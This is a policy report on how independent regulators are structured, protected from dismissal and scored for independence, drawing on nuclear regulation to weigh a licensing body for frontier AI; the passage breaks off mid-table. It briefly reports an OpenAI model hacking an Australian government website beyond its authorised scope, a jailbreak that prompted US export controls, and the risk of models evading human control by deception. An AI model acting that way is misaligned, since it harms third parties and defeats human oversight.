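# Independent regulators answerable to government, and whether they suit the licensing of frontier AI

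## What an independent regulator is, and what a licence for frontier AI would cover

An independent regulator is a public body whose own leaders, rather than ministers, decide individual cases, such as whether a reactor may start up or a company may sell a new drug. It is part of the state and applies a law passed by a parliament, but it sits outside the ordinary chain of command of a government department. Its independence is rarely complete. A minister often appoints its leaders, approves its budget or publishes priorities, and one department, the sponsoring ministry, answers for it within government. Legal forms vary considerably between countries.

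The nuclear industry has the most developed examples of independent regulators. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes itself as an independent statutory regulator that gives confidence that nuclear activities meet the standards Parliament and the public expect. It employs over 600 people and oversees 36 licensed sites, according to *Office for Nuclear Regulation*, a guide by the Institute for Government, a think tank. The ONR is a public corporation under the Department for Business and Trade, but makes its own decisions on cases. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and AI companies have debated whether a similar body should license frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

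### Independent of whom

"Independent" can refer to three relationships, and a regulator can have one kind of independence without the others. Independence from industry means that the regulated companies do not control decisions, whether through money, through officials who hope to work for them later, or because only the companies understand the technology. Regulatory capture is the usual term for a regulator coming to serve the companies it regulates. Independence from ministers means that no politician can order a particular approval or refusal. Independence from the promoting ministry means that the regulator is not part of, or dependent on, the department responsible for helping the industry grow. For example, a regulator could be free of ministerial orders on individual cases but still rely for its budget on an energy department that wants reactors built. A regulator can also have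 any of these kinds of independence in law but not in practice.

An American episode from June 2026 shows why the distinctions matter. On 12 June the US Department of Commerce told the AI company Anthropic that it would place export controls on the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Dasgupta 2026, *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*). *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie 2026) reports that officials had acted on an Amazon researcher's tip about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Two weeks later the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, wrote that he had determined that safeguards were good enough for certain "trusted partners" to regain access to Mythos 5. When the department lifted the controls on 30 June, he said that its work with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable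 5 had also strengthened American leadership in AI (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*).

The regulated company did not control that decision, but the politician who made it runs a department that promotes American business. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did not object to extensive safety testing, but he wrote that month that he disliked "the government picking the customers". An independent regulator would address only part of his complaint. The state would still decide, but officials would use criteria set in advance, and a minister could not choose the beneficiaries.

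### Why governments give decisions away

The most familiar reason for having an independent regulator is expertise. Engineers have to judge whether a reactor's cooling would survive the loss of the electricity grid, and a permanent body can recruit and keep engineers more easily than a minister's private office can. The argument is weaker for AI, because a regulator would have to acquire the expertise that is supposed to justify creating it. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, observed that expertise in machine learning was concentrated in industry and academia and lacking in the US federal government.

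Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist who wrote about European regulation in the 1990s, put more weight on credible commitment. A government may later be unwilling to carry out a policy it wants today. Suppose ministers promise to refuse any reactor that fails its safety assessment. Once a company has spent billions on a nearly finished plant, refusal means losing jobs and electricity immediately, while the accident it is meant to prevent may never happen, or may happen under a later government. Companies can foresee this temptation, so they have little faith in the promise and less reason to spend on safety. The promise becomes believable if the decision belongs to officials with secure terms and a defined duty, because the ministers who would be tempted no longer hold the power. Investors also benefit, since an election is less likely to overturn the terms on which they built.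 A finished AI model resembles the finished plant because the developer has already spent the money on training, and only release will earn it back.

The democratic objection is that delegation works by moving decisions out of voters' reach. Voters can remove a minister who licenses a dangerous plant or turns down a useful one, but not a chief inspector who does the same. Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident, but deciding what chance is acceptable, and how much to add to electricity bills to achieve it, also requires a judgement about values.

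Majone's reply was to limit what parliaments delegate. Decisions that can leave nearly everyone better off, such as how to prevent accidents, suit an independent body, while decisions that mainly shift wealth from one group to another should stay with elected politicians. That distinction is hard to apply to AI. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warn in *Frontier AI Regulation* that regulation can add to the power of established companies, in which case a safety rule also determines who gets to compete. Parliaments can write the acceptable level of risk into the statute and leave the regulator to apply it, but statutes tend to be vague about that level. British safety law requires operators to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which leaves much of the value judgement to inspectors.

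The other reply to the objection is that a regulator answers to several parties, each for something different. It answers to the minister for its spending and general performance, but not for the result of a particular application. Parliament can call its leaders before a committee, ask whether the law is doing what members intended, and change the law if it is not. Courts review individual decisions, usually when a company or a neighbour of the site sues. Judges check whether the regulator had the power to act, followed a fair procedure and reasoned rationally, but they generally do not reassess the engineering. The regulator must also explain its reasons to the public by publishing assessments and consulting before rules change. None of these parties routinely checks whether a given licence was the right decision on its technical merits, so getting that right depends heavily on the quality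 of the regulator's own staff.

### What makes a permission a licence

A licence permits an activity that would otherwise be illegal. It carries conditions, and the authority that grants it can suspend or withdraw it. In British nuclear regulation, a company first writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that it understands and controls the risks of its site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses the case before issuing a licence. The licence then allows that company to use that site for specified purposes throughout the installation's life, subject to 36 conditions on matters such as construction, procurement and operation. Inspectors visit regularly, and if the company breaks a condition, the ONR can respond with anything from advice to prosecution, as the Institute for Government explains.

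Several other arrangements resemble a licence but require much less of companies. In certification, an industry body or outside assessor declares that a company meets a standard. Anderljung and colleagues think voluntary certification is useful groundwork but probably not enough for frontier models. They also consider a supervisory authority that enforces mandatory standards with fines and public announcements. This is stricter than certification, but it mostly penalises companies after they have broken a standard.

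A state uses registration to learn who is engaged in an activity. New York has opened a portal where frontier AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register by 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). From that date they must also publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, but they do not need an official's approval to release a model.

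With voluntary testing, a developer lets a government body examine a model before release but is formally free to ignore the result. That freedom matters less when the government has other ways to put pressure on the developer. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, noted doubts about whether the American testing scheme was truly voluntary, and OpenAI had by then delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

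A practical test of whether a scheme is licensing is whether a company must wait if the regulator never replies. Under registration or voluntary testing, it may go ahead.

China's filing system for generative AI works quite differently in practice from how the rules read. The country's 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms required companies to file details within ten working days of launching a service, which is registration. The 2023 rules on generative AI adopted the same filing procedure. But Bit Wise, drawing on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, reports in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that companies gave the authorities test accounts before launch. Officials tried out the model and the company adjusted it, sometimes over several rounds, until the officials were satisfied. Scholars disagree about what to call this. Angela Huyue Zhang reports lawyers' observation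 that many firms merely register their security assessments, while Matt Sheehan holds that regulators made the process more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they felt satisfied. Judged by what happens when the regulator never replies, Sheehan's description is more accurate, at least for public chatbots in 2024, though Bit Wise found that procedures kept changing and that sources contradicted one another.

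### What the licence would be protecting against

Nuclear regulators sort their work by the kind of harm. Nuclear safety means preventing harm from accidents and malfunctions, for example with a backup generator that keeps coolant flowing when the grid fails. Security means protecting against theft, sabotage and intrusion, such as by posting armed guards at a store of enriched uranium. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that show that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. An inspector counts fuel assemblies and compares the total with the operator's records. Radiation protection limits people's exposure to radiation from any source, including the dose that a hospital radiographer may receive in a year.

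Safety and security carry over to AI fairly easily. Safety includes preventing an AI system from acting outside its authorised scope, as an OpenAI model did when it hacked an Australian government website, an incident that became public in September 2026 (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*). Security includes preventing the theft of a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine what it can do. Misuse, in which a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm, has no close nuclear counterpart. A reactor's customers cannot make a bomb from the electricity they buy, but an AI developer's customers could use the product itself to get help with a biological weapon if the model is capable enough.

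It is harder to say which models would need a licence. Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include letting a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons and evading human control by deception. They say "could" because many of the precautions they propose have to apply before anyone knows what a model can do. They concede that the definition is too imprecise for a statute and suggest using training compute, the computing power used to train a model, as a first proxy. New York's law uses that proxy. It classes a model as frontier if its training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, then uses annual revenue to identify the large developers among the companies that train such models.

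Smith distinguishes three things a licence could cover, which are the computing cluster, the training of the model and its deployment to users. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would hold one to train a model there and another to release it. A single licence could also cover the whole process. Deployment licences have a precedent in medicines, which companies may sell only after proper testing. The case for licensing development as well is that, before release, thieves can steal a model and developers use models internally, sometimes heavily. Anderljung and colleagues point to American rules on experimental aircraft and dangerous pathogens, which require researchers to get official clearance or register before any product exists.

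Each stage would have its own conditions. Smith proposes secure facilities and controls on insiders' access to the model, tests for dangerous capabilities during training and before release, and monitoring after release. He also says the science of AI evaluation is in its infancy. This is a serious weakness in the scheme, because a regulator can enforce a condition only if it can tell whether the developer has met it.

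### From a Senate hearing to the present

The idea entered mainstream politics on 16 May 2023, when Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability and could revoke those licences. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also called for a licensing regime that year. The paper by Anderljung and colleagues followed within months and gave the proposal most of its detail. Its contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so some of the companies that would need licences helped shape the idea, though the paper states that contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley then included licensing for advanced models in a bipartisan framework.

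The 2023 paper was more cautious about licensing than its reputation suggests. It supported licensing only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and said a licence might be too heavy a burden for the models of the day. It is debatable whether models have since met the conditions for licensing. The break-ins of 2026 involved real systems outside the developers' control, but Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has caused widespread deaths or damage above $1 billion. That bill, a draft Anthropic circulated in Congress in October, would not require a licence. The Department of Commerce could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk on that scale.

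By late November 2026 neither the United States nor Australia required a licence to train or release a frontier model, and China came closest to doing so. American federal safeguards remained largely voluntary and the bills in Congress had not become law, according to the lawyer Tam in *United States*. The laws of California, New York and Illinois centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic's two models needed an export licence for under three weeks in June, but the order covered only that company. Australia's government announced mandatory duties and a new regulator on 10 November but has published no draft law, and Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) does not list a licence among the duties. The European Union's AI Act requires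 developers of the largest models to notify the European Commission, but they do not have to wait for its permission. In China companies must register generative AI services before offering them to the public, as Apple did in November for its AI features on tablets and laptops, according to the news report *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). The authorities may take down public services that have not filed, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide. By 31 October 1,245 services had completed the filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The filing duty depends on a service's capacity to sway or mobilise the public, not on how capable the model is, so a very powerful model that a company kept for its own use would seem to fall outside it.

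## Legal form, sponsoring ministry and dismissal of leaders

The choice of sponsoring ministry comes before most other decisions about an independent regulator, and nuclear regulation has an international rule about it.

### Keeping regulation apart from promotion

Article 8 of the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each member country to give its nuclear regulator adequate powers, competence, money and staff. The country must also ensure an effective separation between the regulator's functions and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. *Les acteurs du contrôle de la sûreté nucléaire et de la radioprotection*, a chapter of the annual report of ASNR, the French nuclear regulator, quotes both requirements.

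The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also asks governments, in Requirement 4 of its safety standard GSR Part 1, to make the regulator effectively independent in its safety decisions and functionally separate from anyone whose interests could unduly influence them. The supporting text lists economic conditions, political change and other government departments among the likely sources of pressure.

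Both texts concern functions and don't rule out any particular ministry, so a government can put a regulator under its energy department and still claim to comply, as long as the department has no say over safety decisions. People who think this standard is too weak usually point to the United States before 1974 and Japan before 2011.

In 1954 the US Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission the job of both encouraging a private nuclear power industry and licensing its reactors. The conflict between these roles became public at hearings in 1972, when engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they doubted emergency cooling systems would work as the commission assumed. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Licensing went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and development went to an agency that later became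 part of the Department of Energy.

The split did not change attitudes quickly. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential inquiry led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's practices. The inquiry also thought the commission lacked clear leadership, and recommended replacing its five commissioners with one administrator whom the president could dismiss at will. President Carter kept the commission but strengthened its chair. The inquiry's recommendation is a reason to doubt that protecting regulators from dismissal obviously improves safety.

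Japan put its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was also responsible for expanding nuclear power. Agency officials asked utilities to plant favourable questions at public meetings about nuclear projects. A parliamentary commission reported in July 2012 that the regulators and the operator of Fukushima Daiichi had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all electricity there. The agency had not ordered the work needed to protect the plant against this. The commission blamed the 2011 accident on collusion between government, regulators and operator.

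In September 2012 Japan replaced the agency with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is attached to the Ministry of the Environment. The prime minister appoints its five members with the consent of both houses of parliament. In November 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because of a possible active fault beneath it. This was its first refusal under the standards written after Fukushima.

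These cases are good evidence that combining the two jobs is dangerous, but weaker evidence about the effect of the sponsoring ministry alone, because both countries also changed other things. Japan, for instance, tightened its technical standards and applied them to existing reactors, so the Tsuruga refusal may be due as much to the new rules as to the new ministry.

There is also a reasonable argument for a sponsor that knows the industry. A ministry with no stake in the subject may not notice that its regulator is short of engineers, and it has little reason to fight for the regulator's budget. But it also gains nothing from a fast approval. When the US Department of Commerce ruled on Anthropic's models in June 2026, it was in much the same position as Japan's industry ministry.

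### Which ministry sponsors Britain's regulator

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero has sponsored the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) since 1 August 2026, when it took over from the Department for Work and Pensions. The Prime Minister announced the transfer on 2 July in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026), and the ONR's *Working with government* confirms that it took effect. The Institute for Government names the Department for Business and Trade as the sponsor, citing a government web page that it consulted in January 2026, but official records contradict this.

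The old arrangement deliberately divided control of the ONR between two departments, which describe it in their *Annual Report to Parliament* (2025). Work and Pensions appointed and dismissed most of the non-executive board members, approved the accounts and made sure the ONR had enough money. The energy department appointed the non-executive responsible for security and could issue directions. The two shared responsibility for the chair, the chief inspector, the chief executive and the annual plan, but Work and Pensions had the final say. An energy minister who wanted to expand nuclear power therefore could not choose the chair alone or use the budget to put pressure on the regulator.

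Since August the energy department has administered the grant and made board-level appointments, as well as setting nuclear policy. The Prime Minister argued that the department leading on civil nuclear policy was best placed to ensure that regulation was proportionate and suited to Britain's long-term nuclear ambitions. He said the ONR's statutory independence would not change, and the ONR says it keeps sole legal authority over regulatory decisions.

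That probably satisfies the wording of Article 8, since the ONR remains a separate body with its own functions. But it removes a safeguard that an IAEA team noted when it visited in 2013. According to the UK Government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet* (2018), the team found a clear separation between the Department for Work and Pensions, which answered to Parliament for the ONR's governance, and the energy ministry, which answered for nuclear policy. After Fukushima, Britain's chief inspector had also recommended a law that would let the regulator demonstrate its effective independence from bodies promoting nuclear energy, according to a UK Government policy brief. In late November 2026 the new arrangement was less than four months old, too recent to judge whether it had affected any decision.

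The change also shows how easily ministers can give a regulator a new sponsor. They needed only a written statement and a month's notice to rearrange control that had been divided for 12 years. Anyone designing a regulator who thinks the choice of sponsor matters would have to name the ministry in the statute, or at least require a parliamentary vote to change it.

### Five legal forms compared

A sponsor's influence depends on who appoints the regulator's leaders, how long they serve and what justifies removing them. Five nuclear regulators handle these points differently. The ONR is a statutory corporation, a legal person that Parliament created in the *Energy Act 2013*. The Dutch regulator, the ANVS, is an independent administrative body under a minister, and a general law on such bodies governs its leadership. France's ASNR is an independent administrative authority, part of the state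 but outside any ministry's chain of command. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) is a tribunal that holds hearings and reports to Parliament through a minister. The NRC is a commission of five members, no more than three from the same political party.

| Regulator | Who appoints | Term | Grounds for removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONR, Britain | The minister appoints most non-executives; the ONR appoints its chief inspector and chief executive, with the minister's approval | The minister sets it for most non-executives | For most non-executives, a closed list including long absence, insolvency, a criminal conviction, a conflict of interest, misbehaviour and unfitness |
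| ANVS, Netherlands | The responsible minister | The general law fixes none | Unsuitability, incompetence or other serious reasons concerning the person |
| ASNR, France | The President of the Republic appoints three commissioners; the presidents of the two parliamentary chambers appoint one each | Six years, not renewable | Serious breach of duty, as established by the other commissioners |
| CNSC, Canada | The federal cabinet | Up to five years, renewable | Cause, for members |
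| NRC, United States | The President, with the Senate's consent | Five years, renewable | Inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, though the clause is now of doubtful force |

Britain protects the officials who make nuclear licensing decisions by placing them one step away from the minister. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s description of board roles, the chair and non-executives are not responsible for issuing, amending or revoking licences. Those decisions belong to the Chief Nuclear Inspector, who delegates them to qualified staff. Under the *Energy Act 2013*, the Chief Nuclear Inspector is an ONR employee. The minister can refuse to approve the appointment, but the same part of the Act gives the minister no power to dismiss the inspector afterwards.

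This is a clever arrangement, but a determined minister could still put pressure on the inspector through the board, which hires the inspector. The minister also has to approve the inspector's pay. Non-executives can be removed only on listed grounds, but one of these requires only that the minister be "satisfied" that a member is unfit. A court could review that judgement, but a board member would have to sue to find out how much evidence the minister needs. The minister also decides how long most appointments last, so a member who wants another term has a reason to avoid annoying the department. In a routine use of the power to reappoint, the energy department extended the security non-executive's appointment by three years, to September 2028.

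On paper, France has the strongest protection of the five, and it deals with both problems. Commissioners cannot serve a second term, so they have no reason to please whoever would reappoint them. Ministers cannot decide for themselves that a commissioner has misbehaved, because the other commissioners must establish the breach. The law also forbids commissioners to take instructions from the government or anyone else.

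But the French government still makes the biggest decisions. ASNR grants most permits, while the minister responsible for nuclear safety decides whether to authorise the creation or dismantling of a nuclear installation, after hearing ASNR's opinion. The minister can also suspend an installation that presents serious risks. In 2025 ASNR's commissioners took 29 decisions and issued 19 opinions. A comparable AI regulator might have leaders whom no minister could dismiss, but a minister would still sign the licence for a new frontier model. Such a body would only partly meet the definition of an independent regulator, though if it published its opinion, a minister would find it embarrassing to approve a model the regulator thought unsafe.

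The Dutch regulator, the ANVS, is closer in legal form to a ministry. It has no separate legal personality, so the state formally employs its staff, but they account only to the ANVS for their work there. The grounds for removing its leaders are broad, but they must concern the person, which excludes disagreement over policy. In 2015 the Netherlands moved responsibility for the ANVS from the Ministry of Economic Affairs to the infrastructure ministry, the opposite of Britain's choice in 2026.

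Canada and the United States give licensing to commissions whose members have protected seats, which makes it harder for a minister to replace all the decision-makers at once. In both countries, the statute protects a member's seat, but a president or cabinet chooses which member leads the commission. In Canada, the regulator's head had less security than its ordinary members.

### Two dismissals

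Linda Keen was president of the CNSC in November 2007, when the NRU reactor at Chalk River in Ontario shut down for maintenance. The reactor produced a large share of the world's supply of an isotope that doctors use in scans for cancer and heart disease. The CNSC found that AECL, the state-owned company that operated the reactor, had not connected two cooling pumps to an emergency power supply built to survive an earthquake. The CNSC regarded the connection as a condition of the licence, so the reactor stayed shut and hospitals began to postpone scans.

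In December Parliament passed an emergency law that allowed the reactor to run for 120 days without the full connection. On 15 January 2008, the government removed Keen as president, hours before she was due to testify to a parliamentary committee. The minister, Gary Lunn, argued that she had failed to show leadership while the shortage put patients at risk. Keen said that her job was to enforce the licence and that the minister was interfering with an independent tribunal.

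She challenged her removal in court and lost in 2009, when the Federal Court held that she had served as president "at pleasure", meaning that the cabinet could end the role when it chose. Her protection against removal without cause applied only to her seat as a member, which she had been allowed to keep. The government won because the statute set a standard for removing members but none for removing the president.

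Both sides had serious arguments about the reactor. A regulator that counts only the risk of an accident can harm patients by causing a shortage, and a later review by consultants found failings at both the CNSC and AECL. But Parliament had already settled the dispute in December, when its members voted publicly to accept a risk that the regulator would not. Voters could hold them responsible for that decision. Removing Keen a month later did nothing for the supply of isotopes, but it showed her successors that they could be removed for enforcing an inconvenient condition.

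President Biden chose Christopher Hanson to chair the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). President Trump replaced him as chair in January 2025, as the law allowed, but Hanson remained a commissioner, with a term running to June 2029. On 13 June 2025, three weeks after Trump signed executive orders to speed up reactor licensing, the White House emailed Hanson to say that his position was terminated immediately. It gave no cause. Hanson said the dismissal was contrary to existing law and long-standing precedent. A White House spokesperson replied that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

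Canada's government found a gap in the law protecting Keen from dismissal, while the Trump administration considered Hanson's protection unconstitutional. More careful drafting could have protected Keen, but it would have helped Hanson only if the courts were willing to enforce the clause.

### What the Supreme Court decided in June 2026

The courts took up that question in a case about another agency. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the same grounds that apply to NRC commissioners. Trump cited none of them and said her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

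In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six of the nine US Supreme Court justices held that FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal was unconstitutional. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president. The majority argued that officials who exercise that power do so on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to remove them at will, and that otherwise voters could not tell whom to blame. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection on the theory that the FTC was partly legislative and partly judicial.

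The majority relied on what the FTC does. The agency makes rules with the force of law, investigates companies and decides cases against them internally, and sues in federal court on behalf of the United States. The Court regarded each of these as executive power. It did not define the outer limits of that power, saying that the FTC's work was well inside them, and it explicitly left questions about other officials to later cases.

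The three dissenting justices objected that the Constitution does not mention a general power of removal and that the framers' writings support different views. They also thought the exceptions were arbitrary, and asked why judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court might be exempt from the rule if in-house adjudication is executive power.

The biggest exception came the same day in *Trump v. Cook*. Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook from the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, over an allegation of mortgage fraud, which she denied. A lower court had blocked the removal while the case continued, and the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to lift that order (Bomboy 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). The majority thought the government was likely to lose because the statute entitled Cook to notice of the charge and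 a chance to answer it.

*Cook* is an interim ruling. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) points out that the president could try again with the proper procedure and that no court has yet decided whether the alleged fraud would be sufficient cause. The case is also of little use to an AI regulator, which would lack the history that led the Court to treat the Federal Reserve differently. The Court relied on the Federal Reserve's descent from the First and Second Banks of the United States, which operated outside full presidential control in the country's early decades.

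Neither decision was about the NRC, and commentators differ in how confident they are about what follows for its commissioners. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) treats the ruling as covering them "by extension". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says that members of dozens of commissions likely now serve at the president's pleasure, but notes that the Court addressed only the FTC. DLA Piper is the most cautious, saying only that the NRC commissioners' protection may be vulnerable to challenge.

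The inference about the NRC looks strong, because the commission writes binding rules, decides licence applications and penalises companies, and the majority in *Slaughter* described work of this kind as executive. The day after that ruling, the Court declined to hear an appeal from a dismissed member of another agency, the Merit Systems Protection Board. Such a refusal sets no precedent, but it gave no encouragement to officials in Hanson's position.

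### What a new American regulator could still have

An American body that licensed frontier AI would apply an act of Congress to private companies, which is close to the majority's description of executive power. Congress should therefore assume that the president could dismiss the regulator's leaders at any time.

Giving the decision to a career official, as Britain does, might not protect it from presidential pressure. *Slaughter* did not settle whether presidents can directly remove officials whom an agency head appoints. The National Law Review notes that the answer may matter little in practice, because a president can tell the agency head to remove the official and dismiss the head for refusing. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that parts of the opinion were exceptionally broad.

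Congress still has several ways to control how an agency acts, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Senate can refuse to confirm a nominee. Congress can set a quorum, which stops a commission from acting when too few members are in office, or require a supermajority for decisions. It can also impose procedures that an agency must follow before a decision takes effect. Courts can still review individual decisions after the ruling.

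The effect of these rules depends on how votes are counted. Suppose a five-seat AI commission requires a supermajority of four-fifths of the members present. A president could dismiss the two members from the other party, and the remaining three could approve anything they all agreed on. If the statute instead requires four votes in every case, those three cannot license a model, and the president needs the Senate to confirm at least one replacement, though that replacement could be an ally. Limiting each party to three seats would help, but according to the National Law Review, it is doubtful whether such limits will survive in court after *Slaughter*.

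Licensing gives quorum rules some extra force, because a commission without enough members cannot approve releases that a president might want to speed up. But it also could not vote to suspend a released model that turned out to be harmful. Congress could reduce that danger by letting a single official order a short emergency suspension while reserving approvals for the full commission, though the president could dismiss that official too.

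Another possibility is to protect officials from dismissal if they have no power to make decisions. The Court distinguished enforcement from work of "an investigative and informative nature", which earlier cases had treated as help for Congress in making laws. The leaders of an evaluator that tested frontier models and published its findings, but could not block a release, would have a better claim to protection than the leaders of a licensor. This is an inference from a passage the Court did not need for its decision, and nobody has tested it on an AI body. A president could still license a model against the evaluator's advice, but would find it harder to keep that advice from the public.

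### Scoring independence

Political scientists have tried to measure how much independence a statute gives a regulator. The best-known index, from Gilardi's *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (2002), covers only formal independence, which is the independence provided by law. A coder answers questions about the statute, scores each answer from 0 to 1, averages the scores within each group of questions and then averages the group scores. Gilardi and Maggetti's *The independence of regulatory authorities* puts the status of the agency's head and its board in a single group, and the example here follows that version.

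An AI licensor could be a statutory corporation with a chief inspector whom a minister appoints for five years, or a division of a technology ministry that assesses models and advises the minister, who then decides. Both examples are hypothetical, and a different coder might score some of the answers differently.

| Question | Corporation | Score | Ministry division | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
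| Leader: length of term | Five years | 0.60 | No fixed term | 0 |
| Leader: who appoints | One minister | 0 | One minister | 0 |
| Leader: dismissal | Only for reasons unrelated to policy | 0.67 | At the minister's discretion | 0 |
| Leader: other government posts | Forbidden | 1 | Permitted | 0 |
| Leader: renewal | Once | 0.50 | Unlimited | 0 |
| Leader: independence a condition of appointment | Yes | 1 | No | 0 |
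| Relations: statute declares independence | Yes | 1 | No | 0 |
| Relations: duties to government | Ministry approves the annual report | 0.33 | Full accountability | 0 |
| Relations: duties to parliament | Annual report for information | 0.67 | None of its own | 1 |
| Relations: who can overturn decisions, apart from courts | Nobody | 1 | The minister | 0 |
| Resources: source of budget | Fees and a grant | 0.50 | Government | 0 |
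| Resources: control of budget | Shared with the ministry | 0.33 | Ministry | 0 |
| Resources: internal organisation | Corporation | 1 | Ministry | 0 |
| Resources: staffing | Corporation | 1 | Ministry | 0 |
| Powers: who regulates | Corporation alone | 1 | The minister, with advice | 0 |

For the corporation, the six scores on the leader add up to 3.77, and 3.77 ÷ 6 = 0.63. Relations with government and parliament give 3.00 ÷ 4 = 0.75, resources give 2.83 ÷ 4 = 0.71, and powers give 1.00. The index is the average of the four groups:

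(0.63 + 0.75 + 0.71 + 1.00) ÷ 4 = 0.77

The division scores zero in three groups and 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 for its relations with government and parliament, so its index is 0.25 ÷ 4 = 0.06. Even that small score is an artifact of the method, because the division gets a full point for having no direct obligations to parliament, and it has none only because its minister answers for everything it does.

If the minister could dismiss the corporation's chief inspector at will, as the president can now dismiss an FTC commissioner, the dismissal score would drop from 0.67 to 0 and the leader's group would fall to 3.10 ÷ 6 = 0.52, but the whole index would fall only from 0.77 to 0.74. Yet the minister could then replace any chief inspector who refused to license a favoured company's model. Equal weighting understates the effect of this change because the other protections all depend on a leader who dares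 to use them.

Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop found other problems with indices of this kind. *Measuring the formal independence of regulatory agencies* uses data on 175 regulators around the world and treats formal independence as a hidden trait reflected in many clauses of a statute. Two common items, the method of appointing executives and the scope of the agency's powers, were unrelated to that trait. Leaving both out of the example still leaves a gap, with 0.74 for the corporation and 0.08 for the division. Appointments may still matter, but a coder learns little about the rest of the statute from knowing who appoints the leaders.

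Gilardi's comparisons suggest that an AI licensor would start with less formal independence than an economic regulator. Gilardi (2005) scored 106 regulators in 17 European countries and found that governments gave more formal independence to economic regulators, especially those for utilities, than to social regulators such as those for food safety and the environment. One explanation is that a government seeking private investment in telephone networks has to reassure investors with a credible commitment. AI licensing would count as social regulation because it would mainly protect the public from harm, although developers spending billions on training would also value predictable decisions.

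*Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012) examined whether clauses like these work by comparing the formal and actual independence of agencies in Western Europe. It used data on the appointment of agencies' chief executives as a proxy for political influence. Formal independence was an important predictor of actual independence, and the rule of law and the number of veto players (the parties or institutions that must agree before policy can change) also mattered. The proxy cannot detect a minister's phone call about a particular licence, but the finding fits the nuclear cases fairly well. Hanson's clear statutory protection failed when the president refused to accept it and the Supreme Court later rejected the theory behind it.

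Britain has few veto players, since a government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually rewrite a regulator's statute. In May 2026 ministers announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill, which 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026) calls the most significant proposed overhaul of the country's nuclear regulation in decades. The ONR's closed list of grounds for dismissal will therefore last only while Parliament supports it.

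Research on European regulators has found more party-linked appointees in agencies with greater legal independence. A likely reason is that a minister who cannot later instruct or dismiss a leader has more to gain from choosing an ally. A long, secure term at an AI licensor would then protect the minister's ally as firmly as it would an impartial expert. France divides appointments among three politicians, which makes it harder to install an ally, though much less so when all three belong to the same party.

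## What ministers may tell the regulator to do

A minister who cannot dismiss a regulator's leaders may still be able to influence what they decide. The table lists seven instruments in order of legal force, using an agency that licenses AI models as the example.

| Instrument | What the regulator still decides | How misuse would show |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic steer: ministers publish non-binding priorities | Everything, including how much weight to give the priorities | Approvals become easier soon afterwards, with no new evidence about risk |
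| Secondary duty: Parliament adds an aim such as growth | How to pursue the aim where the main purpose leaves a choice | Written reasons cite growth to justify a weaker safeguard |
| Deadline: the regulator must decide within a fixed time | The result, on whatever evidence it has by then | Approvals bunch just before the deadline, with tests unfinished |
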